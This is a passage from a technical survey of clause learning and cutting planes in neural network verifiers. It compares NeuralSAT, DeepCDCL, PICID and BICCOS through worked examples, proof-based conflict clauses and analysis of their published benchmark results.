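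The measurements of search effort don't settle it either. With restarts, the median number of decisions fell by only 9% and the median number of iterations by only 11%, while the number of solved queries rose by 53%. But medians can miss a large reduction on a minority of hard queries, and the counts for a run stop growing when it times out.

The comparison with other verifiers is less favourable to clause learning than the abstract suggests. α,β-CROWN, which had no clause learning at that time, solved all 60 hard queries. Across all five benchmarks it proved 452 properties to NeuralSAT's 411, though its developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark and NeuralSAT ran untuned. NeuralSAT did far better than Marabou on large networks, which Marabou could not handle, but the 2021 version of Marabou proved one more property than NeuralSAT on both ACAS Xu (138 to 137) and the MNIST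 networks (35 to 34). NeuralSAT's advantage on large networks could come entirely from its GPU-based bounds.

### NeuralSAT after 2023

NeuralSAT's successor, VeriStable, came out within a year. It adds a procedure that looks for ReLUs with only one possible phase, restart rules taken from SAT solvers, and a parallel search that replaces backtracking. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) reports that, with all three additions, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT.

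VeriStable also processes several branches in parallel, including the one that a sequential solver would have backtracked to. A clause learned from one branch therefore comes too late to save work on the others in the same batch, and can help only with subproblems that the verifier has not started.

NeuralSAT came fourth in its first competition, in 2023. Its developers write on the project page that bugs, which they have since fixed, produced unsound results that year. NeuralSAT rose to second place in 2024, according to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's 2025 tool paper, *NeuralSAT*. Ladner and colleagues report that it came fourth of 13 tools in 2026, behind α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT.

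The developers' descriptions of Vibecheck and PyRAT mention branch-and-bound but no learning from conflicts, so a verifier can evidently do well in competition without clause learning. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

### DeepCDCL: shortening clauses in the background

DeepCDCL combines Marabou with the SAT solver inside Z3, a general SMT solver. When Marabou refutes a subproblem, DeepCDCL immediately adds a clause containing the whole search path. It also learns a clause when bound propagation after a split fixes the phase of another ReLU. Liu and colleagues don't say which conditions these clauses include, but the clauses are sound only if they include the decisions that the new bound depends on.

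The shorter clauses come from elastic filtering. Liu and colleagues found that filtering often took significant time, so they moved it out of the main search and into separate threads. A searching thread puts each refuted path into a shared pool and carries on without waiting. An analysing thread takes the most recent path, filters it, and puts the resulting clause into a second pool. Every searching thread collects new clauses from this second pool at the start of its next loop.

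The search therefore never waits for a clause, but the clause may come too late. Suppose a thread refutes "p active, h active" and moves on. If the shortened clause "h is inactive" arrives before any thread reaches the branch with p inactive, the search doesn't have to repeat the refutation there. If it arrives later, the work of shortening it may be wasted. The analysers may also never shorten this path, because they process only the latest one. If the search refutes "p active, h inactive" before an analyser is free, the analyser takes that path instead.

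Liu and colleagues also noticed that filtering sometimes fails on a path that Marabou has already refuted. The linear program starts from the initial constraints, which may be too loose to reproduce a refutation that used tighter bounds from further down the tree. DeepCDCL therefore tests the program with all the phase fixes imposed before filtering. If the program is still feasible, no subset of them can be a conflict either, and the analyser abandons that path. Otherwise, a binary search looks for a smaller conflict.

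The evaluation compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on 20 threads each, with DeepCDCL using ten for searching and ten for analysis. On what appears to be the ACAS Xu set, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou, and was over 100 times faster on 11 problems. On MNIST, after queries that an attack could falsify were removed, it solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall on SAT queries to DeepCDCL's threads entering subtrees without counterexamples and staying until they have refuted them, while Marabou spreads its threads more widely.

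These results don't isolate the effect of clause learning. DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times, which Liu and colleagues say can speed up verification significantly when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and it uses a simplified version of Marabou's data structures for backtracking. Liu and colleagues report no run with these changes but without clause learning.

One case study comes closer. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou visited 179 subproblems and refuted 90 paths, while DeepCDCL visited 17 and refuted five. The learned clauses explain part of the difference. DeepCDCL learned that a neuron a cannot be active, and then that a neuron b cannot be active while a is inactive. Together these clauses fix b as inactive for the whole search. With b fixed, Marabou's bounds ruled out one phase of a third neuron, and a further conflict ruled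 out the other. Here a fact learned in one branch closed off others, and DeepCDCL could not have got this from full-path clauses alone. However, the case study covers a single query, which Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the speed-up.

### Naive clauses or repeated solving

Isac and colleagues divide their predecessors into verifiers that learn clauses naively and verifiers that first refute a subproblem and then run a solver again to shorten the clause. Planet belongs to the second group. NeuralSAT, as described in its 2023 paper, fits the first, although it analyzes conflicts among learned clauses with the standard SAT procedure, which is not naive. Its theory check does not seem to explain each refutation, and without an explanation the SAT procedure has only long clauses to combine.

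DeepCDCL immediately learns the full path as a clause, then learns a shorter clause after running a linear programming solver again. Running the solver on other threads keeps the search from waiting, but it takes processors away from the search and delays the shorter clause.

Re-solving can shorten a conflict, because the filter may find a different refutation that uses fewer decisions than the original. But it takes extra computation, and on some paths the looser linear program finds no conflict. A verifier could avoid both problems by recording, as it computes bounds, which ones each refutation uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), by the same group as PICID, proposed this as a basis for clause learning and noted that, to the group's knowledge, no existing verifier derived its conflict clauses from proofs of UNSAT.

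## PICID: clauses read from proofs of infeasibility

Isac and colleagues built PICID by pairing the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou, which acts as the theory solver. When Marabou refutes a subproblem, it produces a proof, and PICID reads the conflict clause from that proof without solving another linear program.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced these proofs before they were used in clause learning. Their original purpose was to let an independent program check Marabou's UNSAT results. To produce them, Marabou's simplex engine stores, for each variable, the combination of equations that explains its current bounds.

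### A sum that must be zero but cannot be

Marabou represents each ReLU by its pre-activation b, its output f and the difference a = f - b, which is never negative. When the ReLU is active, a is zero; when it is inactive, f is zero. The active branch of a split therefore adds the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive branch adds b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0.

Suppose the verifier multiplies each equation by some weight and adds the results. This gives a new equation, Σ c_j·x_j = 0, which every solution must also satisfy. To find the largest value the left-hand side can take, the verifier inserts the upper bound u_j of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound l_j of each variable with a negative one:

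Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u_j + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l_j

If this is below zero, the sum cannot be zero, so the subproblem contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that weights producing such a contradiction exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The simplex method finds these weights as it runs. They serve as the proof, because a checker only has to add up the equations using the weights and insert the bounds.

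Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs i1, i2 and i3, each between 0 and 1, two ReLUs v1 and v2, and one output o. A counterexample would need o ≤ -2. None exists, because o = f2 - f1 is never below -1. Interval arithmetic could establish this at the root, so suppose the verifier has no upper bound on f1 yet and has to split on v1. In the branch where v1 is active, it uses these weights:

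| Equation | Weight |
|---|---|
| i1 - i2 - b1 = 0 | 1 |
| 2·i2 + i3 - b2 = 0 | -1 |
| f2 - f1 - o = 0 | -1 |
| f1 - b1 - a1 = 0 | -1 |
| f2 - b2 - a2 = 0 | 1 |

The pre-activations and ReLU outputs cancel, leaving

i1 - 3·i2 - i3 + a1 - a2 + o = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 - 0 - 2 = -1, so the branch is refuted.

This calculation used six bounds. Five of them (i1 ≤ 1, i2 ≥ 0, i3 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0 and o ≤ -2) come from the query. The sixth, a1 ≤ 0, comes from the decision to make v1 active, so the conflict clause is "v1 is inactive".

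In the other branch, the third equation is enough to prove infeasibility. Multiplied by -1, it becomes f1 - f2 + o = 0, and the left-hand side is at most 0 - 0 - 2 = -2. The proof uses only the decision that set f1 ≤ 0, which gives the clause "v1 is active". The two clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT.

Neither sum uses the upper bound a2 ≤ 0, which holds because v2 is always active, so PICID leaves that lemma out of the proof.

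### From the sum to the clause

In larger networks, a refutation usually relies on bounds that Marabou derived along the way. Marabou derives some of these from the ReLUs, for instance when a non-positive upper bound on b shows that f is zero. It stores each one as a lemma with its own weighted sum, which proves the bound that the lemma started from. PICID follows these lemmas back to the decisions:

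1. Add up the weighted equations and list the bounds that the sum uses.
2. Trace each bound to its source. Ignore it if it came with the query. If it came from a decision, put the negation of that decision in the clause. If it came from a lemma, put the lemma on a list.
3. Remove from the list any lemmas that the contradiction can do without.
4. For each remaining lemma, take its own weighted sum and repeat from step 1, using only bounds that are older than the lemma.

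The age restriction in step 4 prevents circular explanations. PICID stores the clause it obtains for each lemma, so it traces a lemma only once even if many refutations use it.

The query with h, g and p from the first section shows how an irrelevant decision drops out. Suppose the trail is "p active, h active" and a counterexample needs z at most 0.1, so that y is also at most 0.1. The equation for y can be written as

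y + h + 0.5g - 0.05p - 1.2 = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 0.1 + 1 + 0 - 0 - 1.2 = -0.1. The bounds on y and h follow from the query, and p ≥ 0 holds for any ReLU output. The bound g ≤ 0 is a lemma, which holds because the pre-activation of g is -x, and x ≥ 0 follows from the decision to make h active. The decision about p added the bound t ≥ 0, but neither the sum nor the lemma depends on it. The clause is therefore "h is inactive".

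In the earlier example, elastic filtering had to solve two linear programs to find a one-literal clause. PICID doesn't have to solve any after the refutation, but Marabou has to maintain the explanations throughout the search.

### Dropping lemmas that the contradiction can spare

The maximum of a sum can be far enough below zero that some of its bounds could be looser. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* uses this margin to remove lemmas. Replacing a lemma's bound with the bound in the original query raises the maximum by the absolute value of the variable's coefficient times the difference between the two bounds. This increase is the lemma's contribution. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by contribution and removes the smallest first, as long as the total contribution of the removed lemmas stays below the margin. For a fixed set of weights, no other order removes more lemmas.

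In one of its examples, the maximum is -2 and a lemma has lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. The variable has coefficient 1, so restoring the old bound raises the maximum to -1. This is still negative, so the lemma can be removed. In the query with h, g and p, the lemma g ≤ 0 contributes 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, so the lemma must be kept.

The published pseudocode contains a small error. It removes a lemma even when the total contribution equals the margin. In that case the maximum is exactly zero, so there is no contradiction. The test should require the total to be strictly smaller than the margin.

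Using few lemmas does not guarantee a short clause, because the algorithm counts only the lemmas and not the decisions they depend on. One lemma may depend on five decisions while two others depend on none. PICID's pseudocode also adds to the clause every decision that the sum uses directly, without testing whether the margin could cover it.

A further optimisation in the minimisation paper could lengthen clauses. It keeps a lemma in a sum if another part of the proof already uses it, because removing it from that sum alone would not make the whole proof smaller. But the lemma would still add its decisions to the clause, so a verifier designed to produce short clauses should remove it from the sum anyway.

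The experiments on proof size show that many of Marabou's lemmas go unused. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 weighted sums, including those for lemmas and refuted subproblems. Tracing dependencies reduced this to about 59,000, and minimisation to about 53,000. Verification took 11% longer with both steps, but the average time to check a proof fell from 66 to 8 seconds.

### How the clause reaches CaDiCaL

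PICID connects Marabou to CaDiCaL through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for attaching other programs to a SAT solver. When CaDiCaL assigns phases to some ReLUs, PICID fixes those phases in Marabou and tightens the bounds. CaDiCaL then queries PICID for any phases that follow, and PICID runs Marabou and returns them one at a time.

If Marabou instead finds a contradiction, PICID builds the conflict clause and passes it to CaDiCaL one literal at a time. CaDiCaL combines it with its other clauses as usual and backtracks. PICID then restores the bounds from the earlier decision level.

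To analyse a conflict, CaDiCaL also requests reason clauses, which explain why Marabou forced a phase. PICID constructs each one by applying the same tracing procedure to the lemma that fixed the phase. Suppose p is active, CaDiCaL then makes h active, and Marabou reports that g must be inactive. The reason clause is "h is inactive or g is inactive". If a later conflict involves g being inactive, CaDiCaL can replace that phase with the decision on h and leave p out. A reason clause that listed the whole trail would bring p back into the analysis, even if every conflict clause from Marabou were short.

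PICID also chooses the next split by combining Marabou's own heuristic with VSIDS, a rule from SAT solving that favours variables involved in recent conflicts. The learned clauses can therefore affect the order of splits as well as rule out parts of the search.

### The gain over proof-producing Marabou

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format, Alethe, which several independent checkers can read. Both ran on a single core with 32 GB of memory. The MNIST queries covered the networks with two and four layers of 256 ReLUs, and Isac and colleagues split each query into nine, one for each constraint in the property.

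| Benchmark | Time limit | Refuted by Marabou with Alethe proofs | Refuted by PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 90 minutes | 82 | 95 |
| SafeNLP | 30 minutes | 202 | 246 |
| MNIST | 90 minutes | 165 | 209 |

Across the three benchmarks, PICID refuted 101 more queries, an increase of 22%. On MNIST, however, it found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 36. A sound clause never excludes a counterexample, but a different order of splits can delay finding one, and analysing conflicts takes time away from the search.

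A further configuration ran PICID on 16 cores, with a separate SAT solver for each subproblem and no sharing of clauses between them.

The comparison with NeuralSAT is harder to interpret. Isac and colleagues could generate NeuralSAT proofs for only one benchmark. NeuralSAT's bounding methods make it much faster but are harder to prove correct, so its proofs are less detailed. The proofs also use their own format, and their checker relies on floating-point arithmetic. Differences in running time therefore partly reflect how much each tool proves.

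### How much of the gain comes from the clauses

Besides its clauses, PICID differs from the Marabou baseline by adding a SAT solver and a new decision heuristic, and by including in the proof only the lemmas that remain after minimisation.

Smaller proofs alone can increase the number of solved queries. In the minimisation experiments, which allowed 16 GB and five hours per query, proof-producing Marabou refuted 82 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on 57. With dependency tracing but no clause learning, it refuted 107 and never ran out of memory. That gain of 25 is larger than PICID's gain of 13 on ACAS Xu. PICID's evaluation allowed twice as much memory, so smaller proofs may have helped less there, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the clauses.

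The current version of the PICID paper has no ablation, but the 2025 version compares several ways of producing clauses on a robot navigation benchmark. The networks are small, with 32 ReLUs in two hidden layers. One configuration learns "trivial" clauses, which appear to contain the full decision trail. Another gets its clauses from the linear programming solver Gurobi.

| Configuration | Average time, UNSAT (seconds) | Average time, SAT (seconds) |
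|---|---|---|
| Marabou without clause learning | 8.29 | 0.054 |
| Trivial clauses | 3.18 | 0.094 |
| Clauses from Gurobi | 3.09 | 0.091 |
| Clauses from proofs | 2.34 | 0.066 |

On UNSAT queries, the configuration with trivial clauses was 2.6 times as fast as Marabou. Trivial clauses, which contain the full trail, can't prune a sibling branch in the same tree, so most of this gain probably came from other parts of the new design, such as the order of splits or the way the SAT solver controls the search. Replacing the trivial clauses with clauses from proofs sped up the verifier by a further factor of 1.36, which is the better estimate of what shortening the clauses contributed.

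The estimate may be too low for larger networks. With only 32 ReLUs, the trails are short and contain few irrelevant decisions to remove. The 2025 version doesn't report a run with trivial clauses on ACAS Xu, where the trails can be much longer.

In PICID's ACAS Xu experiment, the decision heuristic mattered little. Learning clauses from proofs cut the average time on UNSAT queries from 8,432 to 3,246 seconds. Adding the VSIDS heuristic reduced that average by less than 1%, and adding restarts instead reduced it by 10%. With both, the average was 2,806 seconds.

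The same experiment tested an extra procedure for shortening the clauses. It increased the average time on UNSAT queries by 9%, to 3,540 seconds. Once the proof has removed most of the irrelevant decisions, finding the rest may take more time than it saves.

### Giving up tighter bounds

These comparisons use a slow form of Marabou. Wu and colleagues note that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features. The 2025 clause-learning version could not use symbolic bound tightening, Marabou's usual linear relaxation method. The weighted sums prove statements about linear constraints, and Marabou's proof format has no rule for relaxing an unstable ReLU.

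On some queries this takes more time than clause learning saves. The 2025 paper includes 1,020 UNSAT queries about neural activation patterns, with input regions that Isac and colleagues had tightened. The clause-learning version of Marabou refuted all of them in 430 seconds on average, and the optimised version refuted all of them in 10 seconds on average. NeuralSAT refuted 1,018, in 766 seconds on average. Isac and colleagues suggest that the tight input regions made the symbolic bounds especially effective.

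Clause learning did better on two harder sets in which every solved query had a counterexample. It solved 396 of 912 queries in one set and 612 of 1,020 in the other, while the optimised Marabou solved 239 and 408. On a simpler set of 235 queries, clause learning solved 37 and Marabou solved 47. NeuralSAT solved 188 queries in the simpler set, but its initial attack found all its counterexamples on the three sets, and it solved none with the attack switched off.

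### Rounding errors and holes in the proof

Marabou computes its weighted sums in floating-point arithmetic, so a maximum that is really zero can come out slightly negative. In the two-ReLU example, suppose a counterexample needs only o ≤ -1. The input i1 = 1, i2 = i3 = 0 is then a counterexample, because it makes v1 active and gives o = -1. The maximum of the sum in that branch is 1 - 1 = 0, which is not a contradiction. If a rounding error makes it -10^-12, a verifier without a sufficient safety margin will wrongly learn "v1 is inactive". The other branch correctly gives "v1 is active". Together these clauses make the verifier return UNSAT, even though a counterexample exists.

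Minimisation can make this more likely, because it removes lemmas until little of the margin is left. A sum that was safely negative may end up close enough to zero for a small error to matter.

PICID has two safeguards. Before Marabou writes a weighted sum into the proof, it checks that the sum gives a contradiction. If the sum doesn't, the proof contains a hole, a step that states the clause without deriving it, and PICID leaves that step to a numerically stable external solver. PICID also uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic when it translates the sums into Alethe.

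The second safeguard is an independent checker called Carcara, which repeats the arithmetic in arbitrary precision. Over 99.9% of PICID's proofs passed their checks. Carcara has not been formally proved correct, and PICID produces no proof for queries that Marabou refutes during preprocessing.

An answer can be right even when its proof is faulty. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou correctly returned UNSAT on 113 queries, but some of the proofs were incorrect. PICID's one wrong answer was on CERSYVE, a benchmark of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. The proof for that query showed which steps could have caused the error.

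Clause learning makes such an error more serious, because a shortened clause carries it into other branches. In a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, a false refutation with 20 decisions on the trail wrongly excludes up to 2^280 combinations of phases. If PICID shortens the clause to three literals, the clause excludes up to 2^297. CaDiCaL can also combine the false clause with correct ones and learn more false clauses.

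These clauses affect the search as soon as CaDiCaL receives them, but Carcara checks the proof only after the search has ended. If a clause's derivation contains a hole or a rejected step, every later step that used the clause is in doubt. An exact solver can resolve that doubt without repeating the whole search, by imposing the few phase fixes that the clause rules out and checking whether that subproblem contains a counterexample.

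## BICCOS: cuts from refuted subproblems, shared by the whole search tree

PICID gets short clauses from proofs, but Marabou can't use its tighter bounds when producing those proofs. Zhou and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN with BICCOS ("Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with Constraint Strengthening"), which keeps the verifier's fast bounds and does not use proofs. BICCOS shortens a conflict clause by removing some of its phase fixes and recomputing the bound. It then adds the clause to the bound computation as a linear inequality, which can tighten bounds even before the verifier has split on any neuron in the clause.

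### Turning a refuted subproblem into an inequality

Let a_i be the indicator of ReLU i (1 for active, 0 for inactive). Suppose the verifier refutes a subproblem whose trail makes the ReLUs in a set P active and those in a set N inactive. Inside this subproblem, a_i is 1 for every ReLU in P and 1 - a_i is 1 for every ReLU in N, so

Σ (i in P) a_i + Σ (i in N) (1 - a_i) = |P| + |N|.

Any other combination of phases makes at least one of these terms zero, which lowers the sum by at least 1. A counterexample cannot lie in the refuted subproblem, so for every counterexample the sum is at most |P| + |N| - 1. Subtracting |N| from both sides gives the cut:

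Σ (i in P) a_i - Σ (i in N) a_i ≤ |P| - 1.

For example, suppose the verifier refutes the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Then P is empty and the cut is -a_1 - a_3 ≤ -1, or a_1 + a_3 ≥ 1. Like the conflict clause, this cut requires at least one of the two neurons to be active.

### Tighter bounds before a split

A linear relaxation can use the cut for "h and g are not both active" before either phase is fixed, whereas a SAT solver can't use the corresponding clause until it has fixed one of them. The relaxation can do this because it bounds each ReLU's output in terms of its indicator a_i. If the pre-activation of ReLU i is at most u, its output is at most u·a_i, which is zero when the ReLU is inactive (a_i = 0) and u when it is active (a_i = 1). The relaxation also allows every value of a_i in between.

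In the example query, h and g both have an upper bound of 1, so h ≤ a_h and g ≤ a_g. Interval arithmetic gave y ≥ -0.3 at the root because it allowed h and g to be 1 at the same time. The cut a_h + a_g ≤ 1 forces h + g to be at most 1. The smallest value of y = 1.2 - h - 0.5g + 0.05p is then 0.2, with h = 1 and g = 0. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the verifier refutes the query without splitting.

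Longer cuts have less effect. If a cut prevents k ReLUs from all being active, the relaxation can still set every indicator to (k - 1)/k. That is 0.5 for two ReLUs but 0.95 for 20, so with 20 the outputs can stay close to their upper bounds.

BICCOS computes these bounds with an extended version of GCP-CROWN, a method from Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. GCP-CROWN accepts arbitrary linear cuts and runs on a GPU without a linear programming solver. It gives each cut a multiplier β, which cannot be negative. In the example, instead of bounding y it bounds

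y + β(a_h + a_g - 1).

For a counterexample the bracket is never positive, so for every β ≥ 0, any lower bound on this sum is also a lower bound on y. Some values of β give better bounds than others. With β = 0 the cut has no effect and the bound is -0.3. The bound rises to -0.05 with β = 0.25 and to 0.2 with β = 0.5. The verifier looks for good multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does for its slopes.

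Before BICCOS, GCP-CROWN took its cuts from a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, a general-purpose optimiser that works on an encoding of the whole network. This worked well on small networks, but Zhou and colleagues found that on the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks from the 2024 competition, the solver could not finish even its initial linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. BICCOS instead takes cuts from refuted subproblems, which are available for networks of any size as long as branch-and-bound can refute some subproblems.

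### Cuts that mention a neuron already split

GCP-CROWN's original formulas covered only cuts whose indicators were still undecided. Once the verifier splits on a ReLU, that ReLU's indicator becomes a constant, so GCP-CROWN needed an extension to handle cuts that contain it.

Suppose the verifier has the cut a_1 + a_3 ≥ 1 and enters a branch where neuron 1 is active. The cut is already true there, whatever neuron 3 does. If the bound computation left out a_1, the cut would become a_3 ≥ 1, which would wrongly force neuron 3 to be active and could make the verifier miss a counterexample.

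Zhou and colleagues changed the bound formulas so that all open subproblems can share one unchanged list of cuts. If a split has made a ReLU active, its coefficient in the cut enters the bound as a constant; if inactive, the coefficient contributes nothing. Without this change, the verifier would have to insert the right constants into every cut separately for each subproblem, since each has its own trail.

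### Strengthening: remove decisions, then verify again

A full-trail cut is already satisfied in every other branch of the same tree, so it cannot tighten any bound there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut from each refuted subproblem:

1. Score each phase fix on the trail by how much the lower bound rose when the verifier made that split. The search has already computed these bounds.
2. Check the multiplier (or dual variable) that the last bound computation gave to each phase fix. Keep every phase fix whose multiplier is positive.
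3. Among those whose multiplier is zero, drop the ones with low scores.
4. Compute the bound again using only the remaining phase fixes and the cuts found so far. If the bound still refutes the subproblem, add the shorter cut.

In the example query, suppose the trail is "p active, h active". Making p active left the lower bound on y at -0.3, so p's score is zero. Making h active raised the bound to 0.2, so h's score is 0.5. If BICCOS drops p and recomputes the bound, it still gets 0.2. The cut is then a_h ≤ 0, which fixes h as inactive in both branches of the split on p.

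The shorter cut is sound because of step 4. BICCOS uses the scores and multipliers only to choose which phase fixes to try dropping. A zero multiplier doesn't prove that a phase fix was unnecessary for the refutation.

The branch where h is inactive shows why, in the version of the query with the threshold at 0.3. Making h inactive sets its output to zero and adds the constraint x ≤ 0, but the multiplier measures only the effect of the added constraint. The refutation uses h = 0 and g ≤ 1 to get y ≥ 0.7. Its worst case is at x = -1, where x ≤ 0 holds anyway, so the multiplier is zero. If the verifier dropped the phase fix for that reason alone, no decisions would be left, and it would return UNSAT even though x = 1, t = -1 is a counterexample. Step 4 catches the mistake because the bound on y falls back to -0.3 without the phase fix.

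The score would have kept the phase fix in this case, since making h inactive raised the bound by 1. But scores can also be misleading, because a split that doesn't change the bound when the verifier makes it may become essential in combination with a later split.

If step 4 fails, the published pseudocode adds no cut for that subproblem. If it succeeds, the algorithm can repeat the process on the shorter set. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the drop percentage to 50% and allowed only one round, so about half of a trail always remained. A subproblem refuted after 20 splits would therefore yield a cut with at least about ten literals, even if a single decision was enough to refute it.

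This method needs one extra bound computation per refuted subproblem, whereas elastic filtering needs to solve several linear programs. The GPU can run these bound computations in batches. Unlike PICID, BICCOS does not produce a proof that an independent program could check.

### Merging cuts is resolution

BICCOS also combines pairs of cuts. Suppose it has found these two:

- a_1 + a_2 ≤ 1 (neurons 1 and 2 are not both active)
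- a_1 - a_2 ≤ 0 (neuron 1 is not active while neuron 2 is inactive)

Adding the two inequalities gives 2a_1 ≤ 1, so a_1 ≤ 0.5. Since an indicator can only be 0 or 1, a_1 = 0. In terms of clauses, "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive" and "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active" together imply "neuron 1 is inactive". This is resolution, the step in which a CDCL solver combines two clauses and eliminates the variable they disagree on.

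The merged cut is stronger than the original pair in a linear relaxation. The point a_1 = a_2 = 0.5 satisfies both original cuts, but the merged cut forces a_1 = 0.

The merging example in the BICCOS paper seems to contain a misprint. It combines a_1 + a_2 ≥ 0 with a_1 - a_2 ≥ 0 to obtain a_1 ≥ 0, which is true of any indicator. If the first cut were a_1 + a_2 ≥ 1, the result would be a_1 ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 1 as active.

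Merging can't replace strengthening, because merging the full-trail cuts of two siblings yields only the full-trail cut of their parent.

### Short trails: several trees and breadth-first order

Because strengthening leaves about half the trail, BICCOS works better when the trails are short to begin with. To get short trails early, it uses breadth-first search, which handles the subproblems closest to the root first. Its earliest cuts therefore come from the shortest trails and are available for the rest of the search. In plain branch-and-bound, the search order doesn't affect the total amount of work because the branches share nothing, though Zhou and colleagues note a slight preference for depth-first search because of how it accesses memory.

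BICCOS can also search several trees with different splits at once before the main search begins. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others. In the example, one tree might split on p first and another on h. The tree that starts with h refutes "h active" after one decision and produces the cut a_h ≤ 0. The tree that starts with p can use this cut under both phases of p instead of refuting "h active" twice. Even a full-trail cut can help in another tree.

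This multi-tree search runs for five rounds. In each round, BICCOS takes the 50 open subproblems with the highest lower bounds and splits each in four alternative ways, producing 400 new subproblems. It then keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees, and continues with an ordinary search.

### The 2024 results

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with two other configurations of α,β-CROWN on the same machine: β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound without cuts, and GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts from a MIP solver. All three used the same branching heuristic.

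The table shows the number of properties verified on three competition benchmarks, the last of which (oval22) has 30 queries. The column for CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR classifier, gives the percentage of images for which the verifier proved the property. The counts for the two intermediate versions of BICCOS are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Configuration | cifar100-2024 | tinyimagenet-2024 | oval22 | CNN-B-Adv |
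|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 135 | 20 | 47.5% |
| GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | 119 | 134 | 25 | 49.0% |
| BICCOS, single tree | 125 | 140 | 22 | 52.0% |
| BICCOS with multi-tree search | 123 | 140 | 21 | 52.5% |
| BICCOS, automatic | 125 | 140 | 26 | 54.5% |
| Upper limit | 168 | 157 | 27 | 65.0% |

The automatic version is the default, and the paper's main results come from it. It turns on multi-tree search, MIP cuts or both, depending on the size of the network and the query.

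The two large benchmarks, cifar100-2024 and tinyimagenet-2024, give the clearest evidence that BICCOS's own cuts help, because the MIP solver produced no cuts there. BICCOS verified six more properties than β-CROWN on cifar100-2024 (about 5%) and five more on tinyimagenet-2024 (about 4%), leaving 43 and 17 undecided, respectively. The single-tree version did just as well as the automatic one, so the whole gain came from strengthened cuts in an ordinary search tree.

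In the ablation, the single-tree version of BICCOS beat β-CROWN on all ten benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points. This gain should depend entirely on strengthening the cuts, since unstrengthened cuts can't help within a single tree, but the paper includes no run with unstrengthened cuts.

Multi-tree search is harder to justify. Adding it to the single tree helped on two of the ten benchmarks, made no difference on four and hurt on four. On CNN-B-Adv, it reached 52.5%, half a point more than the single tree. Zhou and colleagues write that multi-tree search "significantly boosts performance" and credit it with 54.5% on that network, but their table lists that result under the automatic version. The automatic version used an average of 332 cuts per query, compared with 199 for multi-tree search, so the rest of the improvement probably came from MIP cuts.

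On oval22, too, MIP cuts seem to account for most of the automatic version's lead. The single-tree version verified 22 properties, three fewer than GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts. The paper counts cuts on a closely related set, where the automatic version averaged about 5,700 per query and the single-tree version about 150.

### Cuts, subproblems and time

The single-tree version found only 91 to 169 cuts per query on average, depending on the benchmark, but it often needed far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN. The average number of subproblems fell from about 18,100 to 9,800 on CNN-B-Adv and from about 63,800 to 18,600 on CNN-A-Adv, another CIFAR network. It fell less on cifar100-2024, from 1,886 to 1,465, and barely changed on tinyimagenet-2024, from 907 to 903.

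On the network CNN-A-Mix-4, the average number of subproblems rose from about 1,600 to 26,600. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cuts may be less effective there. Another explanation is that each configuration's average seems to cover only the queries it solved. BICCOS verified 55% of the images and β-CROWN 51%, and the additional images were presumably hard, which would raise the average. GCP-CROWN also solved more queries than β-CROWN on this network, and its average was about 18,300. The same effect could hide a reduction on tinyimagenet-2024, where BICCOS solved five more queries with the same average number of subproblems.

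Strengthening took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries, and multi-tree search took another 2 to 10 seconds. Queries that branch-and-bound could finish in a few seconds gain nothing from this extra work, and when the time limit is short, it may cause queries close to the limit to time out. The overhead may be why multi-tree search verified two fewer properties on cifar100-2024, even though it reduced the average number of subproblems to 892.

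Zhou and colleagues also tested the cuts without the GPU by giving them to a MIP solver. They compared it with Venus2, a verifier that derives its own cuts from dependencies between neurons. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks. It used a single integer program, while Venus2 also split on ReLUs to create several stronger ones. The cuts are therefore useful outside α,β-CROWN, at least on networks small enough for a MIP solver.

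### Clip-and-Verify

BICCOS became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2024. The version that won in 2025 also included a technique from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner still used cuts from conflict clauses. The *Clip-and-Verify* experiments provide the best evidence of what those cuts add to a newer version of α,β-CROWN.

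To save time, α,β-CROWN normally computes the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start. Later splits and cuts improve the bound on the output, but the verifier keeps using the old bounds for the hidden layers. Clip-and-Verify uses clipping to update the hidden-layer bounds without propagating bounds through the whole network again.

It does this by translating what the verifier has derived into linear constraints on the input. In the example with the threshold at 0.3, the linear relaxation shows that any counterexample must have x of at least 0.6, so the verifier can discard the rest of the input region. In what remains, h is always active and g is always inactive, so neither needs a split.

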